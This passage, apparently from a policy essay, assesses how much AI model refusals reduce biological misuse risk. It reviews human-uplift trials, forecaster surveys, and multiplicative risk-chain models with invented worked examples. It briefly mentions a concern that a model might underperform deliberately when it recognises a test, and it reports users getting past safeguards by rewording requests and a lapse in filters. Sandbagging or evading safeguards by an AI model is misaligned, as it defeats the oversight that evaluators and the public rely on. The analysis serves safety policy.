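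An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was similar but far smaller. Employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory attempted a routine exercise with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. With about ten participants, the pilot could have detected only an enormous effect, and it found no significant difference between the groups. It was mainly useful for showing how to run such a study and how much time and planning one takes.

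### Much larger gains at a computer

A second study, published the same month as the Active Site results, seems at first to contradict them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that both groups took.

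The ratio looks less dramatic given that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study. Novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. They might have done better with more time, and experts with AI might have scored highest.

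The study also had few participants, and they were split unevenly between the tasks. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Many answers from ten people are weaker evidence than the same number of answers from different people, though a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss as noise.

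In the study, the AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices failed to get, or failed to recognise, the best help the models could give. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both harmful and beneficial uses, so refusals in mid-2025 apparently withheld little of what participants asked for. Developers have since tightened their safeguards considerably, so the figure should not be taken to describe today's models.

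*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to measure AI biosecurity risk empirically. AI greatly improved novices' answers to hard questions but did not noticeably improve their chances of finishing hard laboratory work. These findings are compatible, but the reason for the difference is disputed.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation is that the need for practical skill is still a barrier to misuse. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys some laboratory techniques better than text does. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used the models more in each session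 were not significantly more likely to complete cell culture. If the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill, better written advice will do little to overcome it, and refusing to give that advice will add little protection.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation. They and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on a task in which participants had to make the right decision at the computer before the manual work could succeed. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past that decision, but they found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Many of the 56 had used a wrong option in the laboratory, often after bad advice from a model. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count had made manual skill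 look like the main obstacle.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been more capable to begin with, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. Even so, the reanalysis attributes a good part of the failure to the models' answers rather than to the participants' lab skills.

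Models' answers improve faster than people's practical skills. Rodriguez and colleagues gave the same problems to models from 2026 and found that the newer models avoided several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but a correct answer to a replayed question is still a benchmark result. A new trial would have to test whether novices would follow the advice and then do the work properly.

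Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a protection. Apart from what they show about AI, the Active Site results give this argument some support. More than half of the people who had only the internet managed cell culture, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor. Other parts of the workflow proved much harder than the researchers had expected. "Tacit knowledge" evidently covers some skills that a beginner can pick up in weeks and others that almost no beginner acquired in two months, so it is a poor basis for general reassurance.

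### Novices and trained people

Another objection to drawing comfort from the trial is that it studied novices, who may gain less from AI than people with scientific training do. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which is help that a complete beginner could not use. On this view, serious uplift would appear in novices last, so finding none in them is little evidence about anyone else.

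There is little direct evidence. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a planning exercise with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, in line with the theory, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with doctoral-level biologists. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for those with only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. Both exercises were on paper, and no one appears to have published a wet-laboratory trial with trained participants.

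In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience did not benefit measurably more from AI than people with less. This is very weak evidence against the theory, because the trial excluded everyone with real laboratory experience and compared the groups on only one task.

How much the dispute matters depends on how many novices and how many trained people would try. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance of completing some difficult project from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a trained person's from 10% to 15%. AI doubles the novice's chance but adds only 0.1 percentage points, while it adds 5 points to the trained person's. If 1,000 novices and 20 trained people made the attempt, AI would add one expected success in each group. Novices are therefore the greater worry, despite their poor odds, if malicious novices vastly outnumber malicious scientists, but scientists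 are the greater worry if the numbers are closer. No trial can settle how many of each would try, because that depends on intent, for which the evidence is very weak.

Refusals may withhold the most from trained people, but these users are also the hardest to refuse, because their questions look like those of other scientists and many of them can apply for vetted access. A novice's request is easier to refuse, but the trial suggests that refusing it in 2025 achieved little.

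### What the late-2026 evaluations add

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. In the GovAI version of the essay, the senior author's first lesson was that such trials are too slow for commercial release schedules and should run separately, ideally every six months. The essay says the trials are limited more by a shortage of people who can run them well than by a shortage of money. It also says researchers should start piloting designs for trials of expert uplift now, because these will be harder.

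Nothing on that scale has followed yet. Reflection's November 2026 trial of Beam was a small planning exercise with no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. The company concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift, but the data hardly support that. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the sample as small with one large outlier, which is a reason to leave the question open. Reflection has begun wet-laboratory trials for more capable models, and these should be more informative.

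OpenAI's newest tests are more elaborate, but most don't include a human user. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes the description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work, from designing the experiment to recovering from its own mistakes, using harmless organisms and an advanced facility. OpenAI admits that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. A good score would matter most if automated laboratories became widely available, since a novice who still has to do the work by hand gains much less from a model that can operate instruments. In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science judged the model weak at combining known ideas into new threats. OpenAI has also released a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, described in *Measuring how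 AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than questions based on polished images from published papers, but they too measure the model and not a person using it.

The scores changed little between OpenAI's last two flagship models. SecureBio found mixed changes and no clear increase in biological ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's own results as a slight decline on the easier group of biology tests and a small gain on the harder group. He has a general worry that a model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, but he does not claim that the biology results show this. The larger change is between these models and those Active Site's participants used.

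Anthropic takes a more definite position, though it holds it "with some uncertainty". It places Mythos 5.1 above its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, and below its upper one, which concerns new weapons. The upper threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may already provide significant uplift to relevant actors without meeting the new definition. Because the definition changed, this year's assessment may not be directly comparable with last year's.

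No public laboratory trial supports or contradicts Anthropic's judgement about the lower threshold. The company is inferring success in the laboratory from tests of knowledge and planning. In 2025 that inference would have overestimated how much models helped beginners, but it may be right for 2026 models. It is also a reasonable basis for precaution, since waiting for proof would mean leaving the safeguards off. GovAI's essay similarly advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

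### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core workflow. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups, and greatly overestimated how much AI would help them.

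Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who mastered a technique long ago forget how hard it was to learn. However, the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The forecasters surveyed also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. After seeing the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

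They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. The estimated risk thus grows with uplift but much more slowly, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one barrier among several. The definition also includes accidents, which AI help for malicious novices would not affect.

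The forecasters were judging what a trial result would imply about the world, and some of them probably assumed that developers' safeguards would remain in place. The difference between 0.3% and 0.7% therefore does not measure the value of a refusal that withheld all of that uplift. The figures are better evidence of how strongly informed people connect novices' success in a laboratory with catastrophe. They expect the risk to rise less than proportionally with that success.

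The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If that is right, refusals will withhold only modest practical help from beginners for several years. But the forecasters made this prediction after learning that they had overestimated AI's usefulness in the laboratory, and they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has tended to improve faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected.

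## Conjunction: barriers that must all be passed

An attack meant to cause mass harm takes many steps, and failure at any one of them stops it. Barriers are conjunctive when a person must pass all of them to succeed. How much a refusal prevents therefore depends on how likely people are to get past the other barriers.

### Crimes as sequences of steps

Criminologists have long studied ordinary crime in this way. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Cornish (1994) borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where it means a person's knowledge of how a familiar routine goes. Someone who knows the restaurant script knows to enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script lists what an offender has to do, from preparation and arrival through the main act to the escape and its aftermath.

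Cornish wanted to improve situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances in which people commit crimes rather than their motives. Its designers often had good information about only a few stages of a crime, such as the choice of a target, and concentrated on those. With a full script, they could look for other places to intervene. In an example based on Cornish's work, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing pairs each stage of a car theft with a control. Visible protection on tempting cars affects the thief's choice of target, immobilisers and alarms hinder the theft itself, attendants or barriers can stop the car from leaving, and a tracking system helps afterwards.

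Cornish calls the combined effect of measures at several stages "in-depth" prevention. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from the policy research centre CSET, recommends the same approach for biology, with safeguards at multiple steps that work against threats whether or not they involve AI.

Offenders can often carry out a stage in more than one way. Cornish illustrates this with thieves who disguise stolen cars for resale. Five stages with two methods each give 32 routes, and real crimes probably have more. Experienced offenders also reorder stages or leave some out. A stage is therefore a conjunctive barrier only if nobody can skip it. Its pass probability has to cover every way of getting through, which for AI refusals includes finding the withheld help elsewhere.

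Ekblom and Gill (2015) report in *Rewriting the Script* that the use of crime scripts is growing quickly, but they consider the concept's basis in cognitive science unclear and too narrow. Their criticism has little effect on calculating the chance that someone passes every barrier, because that calculation requires a list of the necessary steps but no theory of how offenders think.

### Multiplying the pass probabilities

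Suppose that people make *A* attempts in some period. Let *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on up to *b*ₙ be the chances of passing each barrier other than refusals, and let *q* be the chance of passing the step at which AI help matters. If the barriers are independent of one another, which real ones may well not be, the expected number of successes is

*A* × *b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*ₙ × *q*

Refusals act on *q*. If they lower it to *q*′, and *B* stands for the product of all the other pass probabilities, the number of successes they prevent is

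*A* × *B* × (*q* − *q*′)

The last term is the drop that refusals cause at their own step. It cannot exceed the absolute uplift the model would have given. The other two terms do not depend on how good the refusals are, but they determine how much that drop lowers the overall chance of success. They do not affect the share of successes that refusals prevent, (*q* − *q*′)/*q*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 attempts and refusals cut the probability that an attempt gets past the AI from 0.4 to 0.1. Each attempt must also pass three other barriers.

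| | Other barriers strong | Other barriers eroded |
|---|---|---|
| Pass probabilities of the other barriers | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Their product | 0.01 | 0.096 |
| Successes without refusals | 4 | 38.4 |
| Successes with refusals | 1 | 9.6 |
| Share prevented | 75% | 75% |
| Number prevented | 3 | 28.8 |

Refusals work equally well at their own step in both columns, but they prevent almost ten times as many successes after the erosion. They are also no longer enough, since 9.6 successes remain with refusals in place, more than the 4 that would have occurred without refusals when the other barriers were strong. Both changes occur because the number of successes that refusals prevent and the number they let through are each proportional to *B*.

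Refusals that divide a pass probability by four can offset at most a fourfold weakening of the other barriers. In the example, the other barriers weakened by a factor of 9.6. To bring successes back down to one, refusals would have to cut the pass probability at their own step to about 0.01 instead of 0.1. A developer could therefore report the same refusal rate year after year while the risk of an attack grew.

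If a single success would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one success may be a better measure than the number of successes. By that measure, whether refusals gain or lose value as the other barriers erode depends on the number of serious attempts. With one attempt, refusals lower the chance of catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.1% when the other barriers are strong and from 3.84% to 0.96% after they erode, so refusals become more valuable. With 1,000 attempts, refusals lower the chance from about 98% to 63% when the other barriers are strong, but after the erosion it is above 99.9% with or without refusals, so they become almost worthless. The real world is probably much closer to the case with one attempt, because biological attacks have been very rare.

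The model also helps explain why Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the risk of a major outbreak to rise less than proportionally with novices' laboratory success. If the trial measured a necessary step and nothing else changed, successful attacks by novices would rise in proportion to that success, however many other barriers they faced. The smaller expected increase makes sense if much of the outbreak risk comes from other sources, such as states and trained people, or if the forecasters doubted that success in a supplied laboratory would carry over to real life.

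### How far to trust the product

Real estimates of this kind multiply several uncertain numbers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Its model multiplies the number of people with a given level of education and enough money by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would overcome the operational obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would become an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the likely number of deaths gives the expected harm.

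Righetti puts the present risk at 0.15% a year. The estimate rises to about 1% if a hypothetical AI system enabled a further 10% of science graduates to do demanding laboratory work and also helped with planning, and nobody added new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% for the present risk and 0.6% for the hypothetical scenario.

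Righetti's 90% interval for the present risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range. If each of six estimates could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of 64. The National Academies made a similar point about DHS's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, whose numbers and rankings depended on assumptions at each of the model's many steps.

These errors affect the three measures of a refusal's value differently. The share of successes prevented is the most robust, because mistakes about the other barriers cancel out. Those mistakes all carry through to the number prevented and the residual risk. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that refusals remove, say, half of some risk without knowing whether the remaining half is tolerable.

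Small improvements at several steps can also compound into a large one. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) demonstrated this with data from OpenAI's planning exercise with GPT-4. Walsh treated participants' accuracy scores on five tasks as the probabilities of passing five steps, multiplied them in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed that a successful attack would cause 100,000 deaths. Expected deaths were 500 when participants had only the internet and 1,700 when they also had GPT-4.

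Gains averaging 28% at each of five steps can produce a difference of that size. Walsh offers the calculation as a theoretical exercise. It is poor evidence of actual risk because it treats statistically insignificant gains in scores for written plans as gains in the chance of carrying out those plans. Walsh also warns that real scenarios may not include every step in the chain.

Barriers do still compound, and this matters for refusals because AI can help at more than one step. If refusals halved the chance of passing each of two steps, they would prevent 75% of successes, but a trial of only one step would show a 50% reduction. A trial of a single laboratory task may therefore understate the effect of refusals on a whole project.

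### Many weak actors and a few powerful ones

The basic model gives every attempt the same chance of success, although a state laboratory and a lone beginner would have different chances. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many actors with few resources or the few with great power pose the greater danger. Their "risk chain" runs from an actor's intent to a biological event through *N* independent steps, all of which the actor must pass.

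The first main assumption is that an actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, so extra power makes a large difference to actors in the middle but little difference to the very weak or to those who already nearly always succeed. The second is that power follows a power law, so each time power is multiplied by ten, the number of actors falls by the same factor, perhaps a hundred. City sizes and earthquakes roughly follow this pattern, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2006) studied it in the severity of terrorist attacks. But the severity of attacks is not the same as the power of potential attackers, so the second assumption remains a guess.

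If *n*(*x*) is the number of actors with power *x*, and *s*(*x*) is their chance of passing one step of average difficulty, the expected number who pass all *N* steps is *n*(*x*) × *s*(*x*)ᴺ. Weak actors are far more numerous, but each additional step greatly reduces their chance of success while barely changing that of powerful actors. Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack did occur, the perpetrator would probably be very powerful. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

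A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.2 probability of passing each step, and ten powerful actors each have a 0.9 probability.

| Number of steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 35% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 71% |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 | 92% |

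Once nearly everyone can pass a step, the chain is in effect one step shorter, even though the step still exists.

Refusals can restore a step to the chain. Suppose they are as hard to pass as any other step in the example and weak actors cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. Adding refusals to a chain of five steps would prevent about 3 of 9 successes, or 35%. Adding them to a chain of three would prevent about 65 of 87, or 74%. With fewer other steps, refusals prevent a larger share of successes as well as a larger number, whereas the share stayed at 75% when all attempts were alike. The share rises here because, as the other barriers erode, more of the danger comes from people whom refusals can stop.

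Righetti's estimates contain the same shift. The model covers about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and 200 million others. If we multiply the central values for each group, treating the operational factor as a success rate, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the present risk. In the scenario with the more helpful AI system, their share falls below 20%, and people with bachelor's degrees account for more than 60%. These shares are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, particularly about how many people in each group would ever try.

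The model also leaves out states and larger organisations. Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the risk chain model, and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, object to AI companies' focus on lone actors. In a passage quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they write that it leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by contrast, argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and so favours AI safeguards, DNA synthesis screening and more spending on intelligence.

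The risk chain implies that both could be right about different periods. While many hard steps remain, states and organised groups are the main concern, and refusals do little to stop them. If several of those steps become easy, lone actors matter more.

### The hardest step

Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on actors. Because of the S-shaped curve, anyone powerful enough to have a fair chance at the hardest step will almost certainly pass the easy ones, so the easy steps stop few additional people.

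Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an actor's pass probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Making one of the easy steps certain would raise the overall chance of success by only 11%. The hard step's pass probability can rise by a much larger factor, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the overall chance tenfold.

Easier steps can be worth guarding too. Refusals that cut the chance of passing an easy step from 0.9 to 0.3 would prevent two thirds of successes. If almost nobody can pass the hardest step, that is a very small number, but the same refusals would prevent more successes if the hardest step became easier.

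*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that one step in creating a new biological threat with global consequences is so much harder than the rest that only highly resourced actors who intend harm could complete it. Montague thinks neither biotechnology nor AI makes this step easier, so governments should put less effort into restricting access for large numbers of people and more into detecting the few large programmes that could succeed. If this is right, refusals aimed at novices would mostly stop people who would have failed anyway.

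Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but the two positions are closer than that suggests. Montague says they concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger, whereas their abstract names a powerful actor as the likely perpetrator unless the necessary steps are few. Montague's estimate that the critical step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones comes from theoretical argument, not measurement. The argument also concerns only novel threats on a global scale, and a much smaller attack could still cause mass harm.

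Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single technical step now blocks every attempt, or that every attempt would succeed if that step disappeared. Righetti adds that removing one layer of defence matters less when the other layers are strong, and that the effects of removing several can multiply.

The Active Site trial suggests that laboratory work is one of the harder steps for beginners. Better models and automated laboratories could both make it easier, and either would make refusals more valuable. Refusals would withhold more help if models could really teach the work. If automated laboratories did the work instead, more people could be stopped only by the remaining barriers, including refusals.

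### Attempts, delay and exposure

The calculations so far have held the number of attempts fixed, but people are more likely to try something that looks achievable. Situational crime prevention relies on this. Cornish explains that its measures change the risk, effort and reward of a crime, which can influence a person's decision to attempt it as well as the outcome. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted.

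Righetti's model therefore doubles the rate of attempts among people without doctorates in the AI scenario. If the central values are simply multiplied, the risk rises about eightfold with the extra attempts and a little under fivefold without them. There is no good evidence that the rate would exactly double, but assuming no change would probably be worse. In the earlier worked example, if the erosion of other barriers also doubled attempts to 2,000, refusals would prevent 57.6 successes and 19.2 would still occur. Refusals may also discourage some people from starting. If so, a model that counts only the effect of refusals on *q* undervalues them.

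A barrier that stops no one outright can also help, because getting past it takes time and some people will give up. Righetti uses terrorist case studies, data on attackers' preparations and a survey of forecasters to estimate that the number of people willing to continue falls by about half each time the required effort doubles. Of those who would spend one month preparing an attack, about 16% would persist for six months and 8% for twelve. The twelve-month figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

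On the central estimate, a barrier that lengthened a project from six months to twelve would make half of the remaining people quit. It would also give police, colleagues and suppliers more time to notice those who continued. If the chance of discovery were 5% a month (an invented figure), the chance of escaping notice would fall from 74% over six months to 54% over twelve. Together, these effects would reduce successes by about 63%, even if everyone who persisted eventually got past the barrier.

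Early discovery is useful partly because the law allows police to act before the main crime is committed. Cornish points out that offences such as conspiracy and "going equipped" apply to particular stages of a crime, just as physical controls do.

A refusal delays a user by a few minutes if they reword the question, but it could delay them by months if they go back to textbooks and trial and error. Righetti argues that few novices would persist for longer than three to six months, so AI would have to help those who would otherwise stop after that time to raise the overall success rate much. A refusal that removed a shortcut would also matter most for these people. Users who keep rewording their questions may eventually get an answer, but each attempt gives the developer's monitoring another chance to flag the account.

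## Dependence: barriers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each barrier gives the probability of passing them all only if the barriers are independent, meaning that someone who has passed one is no more likely than anyone else to pass the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes of layered security that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and says that the product of the failure rates needs correcting wherever the layers are not independent.

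Dependence between barriers can make it far more likely that they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

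Barriers to misuse fall between these extremes. Skilled people find every barrier easier to get past, a single cause can weaken several barriers at once, and those responsible for one barrier may be less careful because they trust the others.

### Able people pass every barrier more easily

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people each attempt an attack and face two barriers. Ten are strong and pass each barrier with a probability of 0.9. The other 990 are weak and pass each with a probability of 0.01.

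| | Weak | Strong | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of passing each barrier | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0189 on average |
| Expected to pass the first barrier | 9.9 | 9 | 18.9 |
| Expected to pass both barriers | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

An analyst who knew only the averages would multiply 0.0189 by itself and predict 0.36 successes. The true figure is 8.2, about 23 times as many.

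The prediction fails because the first barrier stops weak actors far more often than strong ones. Strong actors are 1% of those who start but almost half of those who reach the second barrier. The average chance of passing the second barrier, among people who reach it, is therefore 43%, not 1.9%. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the people who do well at one barrier also tend to do well at the other. The covariance accounts for 7.8 of the 8.2 successes.

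An analyst could therefore measure the average pass rate at each barrier perfectly and still miss most of the risk. Trials with novices have the same limitation. They can show how hard laboratory work is for a typical beginner, but the people who reach that stage of a real attempt may not be typical.

### What refusals add in a mixed population

Now suppose the first barrier is AI refusals and the second is physical, such as the difficulty of laboratory work. Without refusals, weak actors would pass the first step with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01. Strong actors would still pass with probability 0.9, because they don't need the model's help. The table compares the effect of refusals before and after the physical barrier erodes for weak actors.

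| | Physical barrier intact (weak pass at 0.01) | Physical barrier eroded (weak pass at 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by weak actors without refusals | 0.5 | 14.9 |
| Successes by weak actors with refusals | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Successes by strong actors, with or without refusals | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Successes that refusals prevent | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Share of all successes that refusals prevent | 5% | 52% |

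Refusals cut weak actors' chances of success by four-fifths in both columns. While the physical barrier is intact, this achieves little, because that barrier would stop nearly all of the same people anyway. Once it erodes, refusals prevent about half of all successes. The Active Site trial suggests that beginners in 2025 were closer to the first column, since few of them finished the laboratory work with or without AI. Automated laboratories that accepted outside customers without checking their requests could move beginners towards the second.

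The result depends heavily on the assumption that refusals do not affect strong actors. If refusals lowered a strong actor's chance of passing the first step from 0.9 to 0.8, they would prevent another 0.9 successes. That is more than twice what they prevent among all 990 weak actors while the physical barrier is intact. A slight effect on insiders and states could therefore prevent more successes than a large effect on novices.

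### Insiders and states

An insider's job can get them past several barriers at once. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. It also discusses the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected at least 22 people in the United States and killed five. Bunn and Sagan write that the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute. A person in that position already has knowledge, skill, materials and a laboratory, so an AI model's refusal would withhold very little.

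Chan and colleagues similarly argue that model-level AI safeguards are less effective because insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. Refusals also do little to constrain states, which can run models that no outside company controls.

But few insiders have access to everything. A technician who can reach dangerous materials may not know how to use them, and a scientist may know one field well but not a neighbouring one. Such people might turn to an AI model for what their job does not provide, and then a refusal or a flagged account could matter. The strong group in the example is probably more varied in reality, and refusals would hinder only some of its members.

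### One cause, several failures

Barriers can also fail together when everyone who faces them is equally able. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article about accidents in medicine, gives the best-known picture of this. It compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

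Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. The eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biology filters looks like a latent condition.

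Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes a clear case of failures with a shared cause. In 1982, a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The crew restarted them once the aircraft had dropped below the cloud. The industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. Having four engines protected the aircraft very well against a fault in one, but not against ash, which affected them all. Identical backups are especially vulnerable to shared causes. When the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down in 1996, its backup, which ran the same software, shut down for the same reason milliseconds later.

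Even a rare shared cause can account for most of the risk that two barriers fail together. If each barrier fails in 1% of attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000.

In the United States, one plausible shared cause of failure is a cut to the federal budget, which pays for advice to chemical sites, the health department's biosecurity work and the planned testing of DNA screening services. These protect against different steps of an attack, but one round of cuts could weaken all three.

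The Swiss cheese model suits accidents better than deliberate attacks. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. An attacker, unlike a medical error, may look for the next hole. Bunn and Sagan warn that engineers trained in safety often overlook this and assume that a system is secure once it blocks the routes its designers thought of. Failure rates from accidents or routine use may therefore make barriers look more independent than they would be against someone who studied them.

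### Is AI a shared cause?

AI could weaken several barriers at once because one system can supply knowledge, guide practical work and run equipment. Earlier technologies mostly affected one barrier at a time. A textbook conveys knowledge but can't be used to examine a failed experiment, and a laboratory robot used to need an expert to program it.

Chan and colleagues cite one AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments and another that planned routine cell culture and carried it out with a robot, getting results comparable to manual work. They warn that the physical barrier between digital help and real capability could fall as automated laboratories mature, and they see signs that this has begun.

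So far, AI has improved novices' answers far more than their laboratory results, and it does little to help anyone obtain controlled materials. There is therefore little reason yet to think that it weakens every barrier together.

To the extent that AI is a shared cause of barriers failing, refusals are more valuable, because refusing one user can keep several barriers in place. But a failed refusal can weaken all of them for the same person. Suppose that a model's help would raise each of the 990 weak actors' chance of passing the knowledge barrier from 0.01 to 0.05 and the practical barrier from 0.01 to 0.3, and that refusals fail for one weak actor in ten. Averaging the chance of passing each barrier across these actors and multiplying the averages gives about 0.5 expected successes. The correct expected number is about 1.6, because the people who get help with one barrier also get help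 with the other. This dependence makes refusals less valuable, but they would still prevent almost 90% of the 14.9 successes expected with unrestricted access.

The safeguards may also fail together because trained refusals, filters and much of the monitoring all rely on AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews evidence of shared failures in software. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. A majority vote among five of these programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent. Other research in the review found that models' errors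 become more alike as the models become more capable.

Screening biology requests is a different task from writing code, so these figures don't apply to it directly. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also showed that a model's refusals can fail while its filters still work. But the same company is responsible for both the refusals and the filters, and if it misjudges what counts as dangerous, the mistake could affect every safeguard it builds.

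### Guardians who trust the other layers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. His argument is about redundancy, the use of backups so that a system survives when one part fails. Barriers to misuse are redundant for the defender, because an attack fails if any necessary barrier holds.

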